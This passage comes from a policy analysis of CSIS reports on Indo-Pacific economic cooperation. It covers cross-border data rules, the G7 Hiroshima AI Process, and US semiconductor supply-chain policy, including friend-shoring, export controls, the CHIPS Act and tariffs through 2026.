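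Japan's privacy regulator has taken a similar approach. In its April 2026 strategy, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) planned to offer companies several legal routes for transferring data: certification, standard contracts, and agreements between governments that recognize each other's data protection. Each route has its own test of trust, and a company chooses the route that suits the transfer. This is probably the most realistic way to carry out the CSIS recommendations, but it leaves companies with several sets of requirements to learn.

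### What the signed papers say about AI

Nearly everyone Arasasingham and co-authors interviewed for CSIS's January 2023 brief was concerned about the responsible use of AI in the Indo-Pacific. Companies wanted principles for governing AI, partly because they feared Chinese and European rules would be less friendly to innovation. Congress had passed several AI provisions in a defense law. Unions worried about the use of AI in hiring, firing and managing workers. One union official raised the risk of discrimination, citing Amazon's use of AI "to hire and fire workers".

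Because of this shared concern, the authors expected agreement on AI to be easier than on data flows. They recommended that the United States work with people at home and partners in the region on "common approaches" to the responsible use of AI, workplace management software and the collection of biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans.

The proposals are not much more specific than that. The authors did not say what an employer should have to disclose, whether a worker could challenge an automated decision, or whether the rules should bind governments. If a company used software to reject job applicants, it might be satisfied with a voluntary principle of fairness, while a union might want regulators to inspect the algorithm. Both could tell an interviewer they care about responsible AI and still disagree about this case. The case would also reopen the dispute over source code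 and algorithms that already divided them on digital trade. The interviews therefore show a shared concern but little agreement on what to do about it.

Governments have since connected AI and data more directly than these papers did. At their 2025 summit in Canada, G7 leaders linked DFFT to the development of trustworthy AI. Japan's program with ASEAN includes data governance in AI development.

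### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 had discussed principles for AI since 2016. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI covering subjects including copyright, transparency and disinformation. On 30 October, the leaders issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing systems for risks and publicly reporting their abilities and limits. In their statement that day, the G7 (2023) leaders also asked ministers to complete a wider policy framework with the OECD by the end of the year.

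Two additions kept the process going. In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that support the process's aims, including many outside the G7, and the group now has a 2026 action plan. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting framework for companies to describe how they apply the code.

Arasasingham and Goodman wrote before the summit and did not compare DFFT with the AI process, but both leave national laws in place and rely on voluntary cooperation supported by the OECD. In Hiroshima, the leaders called for interoperability between AI governance frameworks while accepting that members' policies might differ, much as they did for data.

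The AI process has a clear advantage over DFFT because it has an agreed list of eleven actions, so anyone can check a company's report against it. But the CBPR system is stricter about assessment, because an outside assessor examines a company before certifying it. Under the AI reporting framework, companies describe their own practices, so a developer could give a complete account of its safety testing without showing that the testing was any good.

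The United States and Japan also signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in October 2025 that covers AI research, standards and exports. There is less evidence of joint work on data rules. In March 2026, Japan's Digital Agency named the United States as a partner on data governance, but its summary of recent progress with individual partners covered only the European Union, Britain and ASEAN.

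## How did Arasasingham and co-authors propose to secure semiconductor supply chains?

In their August 2022 report, Reinsch and colleagues advised the United States to secure its chip supply by relying on a few trusted partners. A chip shortage during the pandemic had made the subject urgent. Demand rose 17 percent between 2019 and 2021, and production did not keep up. One projection put the car industry's lost revenue at $210 billion.

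US officials also worried about relying on East Asian factories as relations with China worsened. In April 2022, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen recommended "friend-shoring", moving production to allied or trusted countries instead of bringing it all home. Arasasingham and co-authors tried to work out which countries would be suitable.

### How a chip crosses borders

An American company like Qualcomm might have its engineers in California design the circuits for a new phone chip. Design depends heavily on research, and chip companies spend more than 18 percent of revenue on research and development. Qualcomm has no factories, so it would send the design to a contract manufacturer, or foundry, perhaps in Taiwan.

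The foundry prints the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. This step, fabrication, needs the most expensive buildings and machines. A standard factory costs about $5 billion and an advanced one over $20 billion. Lithography machines use light to transfer the circuit pattern from a stencil to the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Corrado writes in *Clash or Consensus*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, that one of these machines has 100,000 parts and fills 40 freight containers. The foundry may also need specialty gases from Germany, and only Lasertech, a Japanese company, makes the equipment for testing the most advanced stencils.

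The wafer might then go to Malaysia, where another contractor cuts it into chips, packages them and tests them. This stage adds only about 10 percent of a chip's value, but the phone maker can't use the chip without it.

American companies made 47 percent of the world's chip sales in 2020, but factories in the United States had only 12 percent of manufacturing capacity in 2019, down from 37 percent in 1990. The two figures differ because American companies design and sell many chips that foundries abroad manufacture. Arasasingham and co-authors blamed the fall in manufacturing on high labor costs and too little government support for research.

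A new American factory would bring back only the middle step. It would still need the Dutch machines, and its chips might still go to Asia for packaging. Reinsch and colleagues therefore considered self-sufficiency "probably unattainable" and thought that pursuing it would raise prices and make American companies less competitive.

### Which partners did the authors prefer?

The authors would require a partner to support technology, through helpful regulation or public money for research, and to have export controls consistent with American ones.

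The second condition included complying with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States restrict sales of some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. For example, if a Taiwanese foundry makes a chip with American machines, the United States can stop it from selling the chip to a blacklisted Chinese company. A partner would therefore have to accept American limits on its own companies' exports.

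The authors assessed Japan, India and Australia, the United States' partners in a security group called the Quad, and five European Union members.

Japan was the strongest of the three Quad countries. It had 84 chip factories, more than any other country, but most were behind the latest technology and Japan imported 64 percent of its chips. Its share of the world market had fallen from 50 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent. The authors gave several reasons:

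- Japanese companies made chips mainly for their own products, while the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made them for many customers.
- They concentrated on memory chips instead of the processors that do the computing.
- A 1986 agreement with the United States aimed to give foreign producers 20 percent of the Japanese market.

Japan was still strong in materials, image sensors and specialized equipment. It had also joined the sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine and agreed to work with Washington on export controls.

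India had over 500,000 engineers working on chip design, but its only two chip factories were government-run and mainly served defense and space programs. It had offered $10 billion to attract manufacturers, though water shortages and power cuts put investors off. It had also refused to join the sanctions on Russia, which made the authors doubt it would follow American export controls. Australia had joined the sanctions but had almost no chip industry. It mainly offered some design expertise and deposits of silica, the raw material for wafers.

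In Europe, the authors preferred the Netherlands for its machines, Germany for its industry and chemicals, and Belgium for Imec, a research center that works on chips two or three generations ahead of current production. They had more doubts about France because of its bureaucracy and about Italy because of its unstable governments and changing policy toward China. Their final list was Belgium, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

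The Netherlands and Belgium were weaker on export controls than this list suggests. The Dutch government had blocked the sale of ASML's most advanced machines to China only after heavy American pressure, and Belgium leaves export licensing to its three regions.

A bigger problem is that Arasasingham and co-authors did not assess Taiwan or South Korea. Corrado put Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors and similar chips at 92 percent in 2019. If a war or blockade had stopped Taiwan's exports, none of the four recommended countries could have replaced those chips quickly. The list is therefore more useful for choosing research partners and equipment suppliers than for replacing Taiwan's factories.

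### What should the partners do?

The authors based their main recommendations on interviews:

- Decide with allies whether the aim is to prevent shortages or to slow China's progress.
- Keep trade policy predictable, and negotiate a new Information Technology Agreement to lower tariffs on more technology products.
- Coordinate subsidies so that allies do not build too many factories.
- Avoid "blanket export controls".
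- Consider a small export control group that would work like the Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing forum for controls on arms and sensitive technology.

The first recommendation matters because the two aims can conflict. If carmakers run short of basic chips, the government can encourage more production wherever it is reliable. But slowing China's military progress means blocking sales of the best chips and machines, which loses allied companies customers and may disrupt supply.

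### Do export controls reduce research?

Reinsch and colleagues argued that broad controls could weaken American technology because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If a company spends 18 percent of its revenue on research, losing $1 billion in sales to China would cut its research budget by about $180 million. A foreign competitor could win those customers and spend the money on its own research.

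Corrado described the same link between sales and research. He cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American research spending would fall by 2 to 10 percent if China met 40 percent of its own chip needs by 2025. The estimate concerns competition from Chinese producers, but export controls could also reduce sales.

The argument is plausible, but the authors did not estimate the size of the effect, which depends on whether a company can find other buyers. AI chip makers have had plenty of demand outside China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. Companies selling ordinary chips or factory equipment may find it harder to replace Chinese customers. The missing estimate matters more because the chip industry funded the report and had an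 interest in continuing to sell to China.

The authors did not define "blanket" controls. Their closest example was a possible decision to classify semiconductors as a "foundational" technology, which could have required export licenses even for standard chips in everyday products. It is therefore unclear whether they would have opposed broad controls on advanced chips alone.

The security case is strongest for advanced chips. A chip that trains a commercial AI model can also train one for designing weapons or planning cyberattacks, and the seller may be unable to tell how a buyer will use it. A ban on sales to the Chinese military is easy to evade if a civilian company can buy the chips and share them. Restricting the most powerful chips for all Chinese companies is easier to enforce. In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security,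 the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said such chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

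On 7 October 2022, two months after the report, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. The controls did not cover every chip, but they also applied to many foreign companies that used American technology. In May 2023, Benson, Reinsch and Japhet Quitzon, without Arasasingham, published *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity*, a CSIS paper funded by Samsung. They reported that governments and companies were still confused about the October controls. This supports the earlier advice to make policy predictable, but it does not show that the controls reduced research.

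### Could China buy from someone else?

Reinsch and colleagues also warned that if most countries restricted chip sales but a few did not, China could still buy chips from those few, and American companies would lose the sales. This is a good argument for acting with allies, but it doesn't show that the controls themselves should be narrow.

It also applies less to some products than to others. Many countries make basic chips, but China has no other source for ASML's most advanced machines if the Dutch government blocks their sale. Corrado estimated that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together had about 90 percent of production capacity for advanced chipmaking equipment. So an agreement among those three governments could achieve a lot.

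Even so, controls on machines have not stopped Chinese progress. Corrado noted that in 2022 the Chinese foundry SMIC was reportedly selling chips more advanced than American restrictions were meant to allow. Reinsch and colleagues had thought it "very unlikely" that even a well-coordinated group could keep critical chip technology from China in the long run. The aim of the controls was to gain time for allied countries to develop the next generation of chips.

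### A smaller Wassenaar Arrangement

Since 1996, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have coordinated their controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement had 42 members in 2022, including Russia. Each government makes its own licensing decisions. Arasasingham and co-authors complained that the arrangement was slow and could only advise its members, and that Russia's membership made it hard for the arrangement to work effectively after Russia invaded Ukraine.

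They suggested that a smaller group could include France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and possibly Taiwan, which is not in Wassenaar. This group would exclude Russia and could probably decide faster. But if it worked like Wassenaar, it could still only advise its members. If they agreed to stop selling a certain machine to China and Japan later licensed a sale, the others could complain, but the proposal included no way to stop the sale or penalize Japan.

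A September 2023 article in The Diplomat proposed a similar group of seven chip-producing countries, including Taiwan and Britain. It suggested that the group start by mapping the supply chain together and planning for a crisis over Taiwan, because allies agreed more about that danger than about China's chip industry.

Governments took a more limited route. By May 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had joined the American restrictions on exporting chip technology to China. In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, Andreas Schumacher cited this deal as proof that case-by-case agreements can succeed, though he thought new frameworks might still be needed. The Trump administration has since used trade deals with individual countries to seek promises that they will copy American export controls.

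The authors had wanted Washington to work with allies from the start. Instead, it imposed the October 2022 controls alone and got Japanese and Dutch support later. Acting alone did not rule out cooperation, and it may have pressured the allies to decide. But South Korean companies received a one-year exemption, which shows how difficult it could be to form a larger group. Samsung and SK Hynix had major factories in China, and one SK Hynix plant there produced more than 40 percent of the company's output of its main type of memory chip.

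### The CHIPS Act and cooperation with Japan

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022, a week after the report came out. The law provided $52.7 billion to build up the American chip industry. The bill described in the report set aside $39 billion of this for manufacturing incentives, less than the full cost of two advanced factories, so the program depended on companies investing much more of their own money. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $40 billion, and Samsung planned a $17 billion factory in Texas.

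Companies that accept the money must agree not to significantly expand chip production in China for ten years, with some exceptions for older types of chips. This gives a foreign manufacturer a reason to choose the United States over China, but it does little for a country like Malaysia that wants more of the work.

The May 2023 CSIS follow-up argued that the administration had not connected the CHIPS money to its work with IPEF partners. Some of those governments told its authors that the funding process was a "black box". The paper called for more emphasis on friend-shoring, including tariff cuts for partners, and more technology sharing with them.

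One example is Rapidus, a Japanese chip company that planned to use IBM patents to make two-nanometer chips, a generation more advanced than any then in mass production. If it succeeded, it would combine American research with Japanese manufacturing and provide a source of advanced chips outside Taiwan.

Rapidus had not yet made any chips when Arasasingham and co-authors wrote in the follow-up that many people considered it the leading success of American cooperation on chips, so that judgment was premature. By May 2023 the company had about $2.4 billion, or about an eighth of the cost of an advanced factory. Roughly $550 million of that came from the Japanese government. The co-authors recognized that Rapidus would need much more money.

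### Chip controls in 2025 and 2026

The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. It came closer to blanket controls than the 2022 restrictions because it also covered sales to friendly countries. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The episode supports the authors' concern about burdening allies, but it offers no evidence about the effect on research because the rule was never enforced.

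A narrower rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses a way around the earlier controls. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them in a data center abroad, send its data there over the internet and train a model without any chips entering China. Under the rule, exporters need a license if they know that a data center will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

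The Bureau of Industry and Security also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that the chips would reach unauthorized users. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau threatened penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

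The authors were right that third countries could weaken export controls, although they were mainly thinking of countries that would sell China their own chips. The new rule concerns American technology in partner countries, and four of the five countries it names belong to IPEF. The rule also makes friend-shoring harder. A Singaporean company building a data center in Singapore may now need a license for chips that an American competitor there can buy without one.

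### Tariffs instead of friend-shoring

The Trump administration has moved away from the authors' proposal to lower technology tariffs. In January 2026, it put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips but exempted those for American data centers, Hsiao reported. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). In August the White House added a 15 percent tariff and minimum prices on products made from polysilicon, a raw material for chips and solar panels that comes mainly from China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips* (2026).

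Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in early September that the administration was planning a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Under such a policy, chips made in Japan could face a tariff even if Japan followed every American export control. Companies would have more reason to build in the United States than in a trusted partner country.

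Tariffs may also affect chip production less than their supporters hope. In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, Schumacher pointed out that most chips enter the United States inside products such as phones and computers. A tariff on separate chips would not cover those chips. A tariff on finished products would, but it might give manufacturers little reason to change suppliers for one inexpensive chip.
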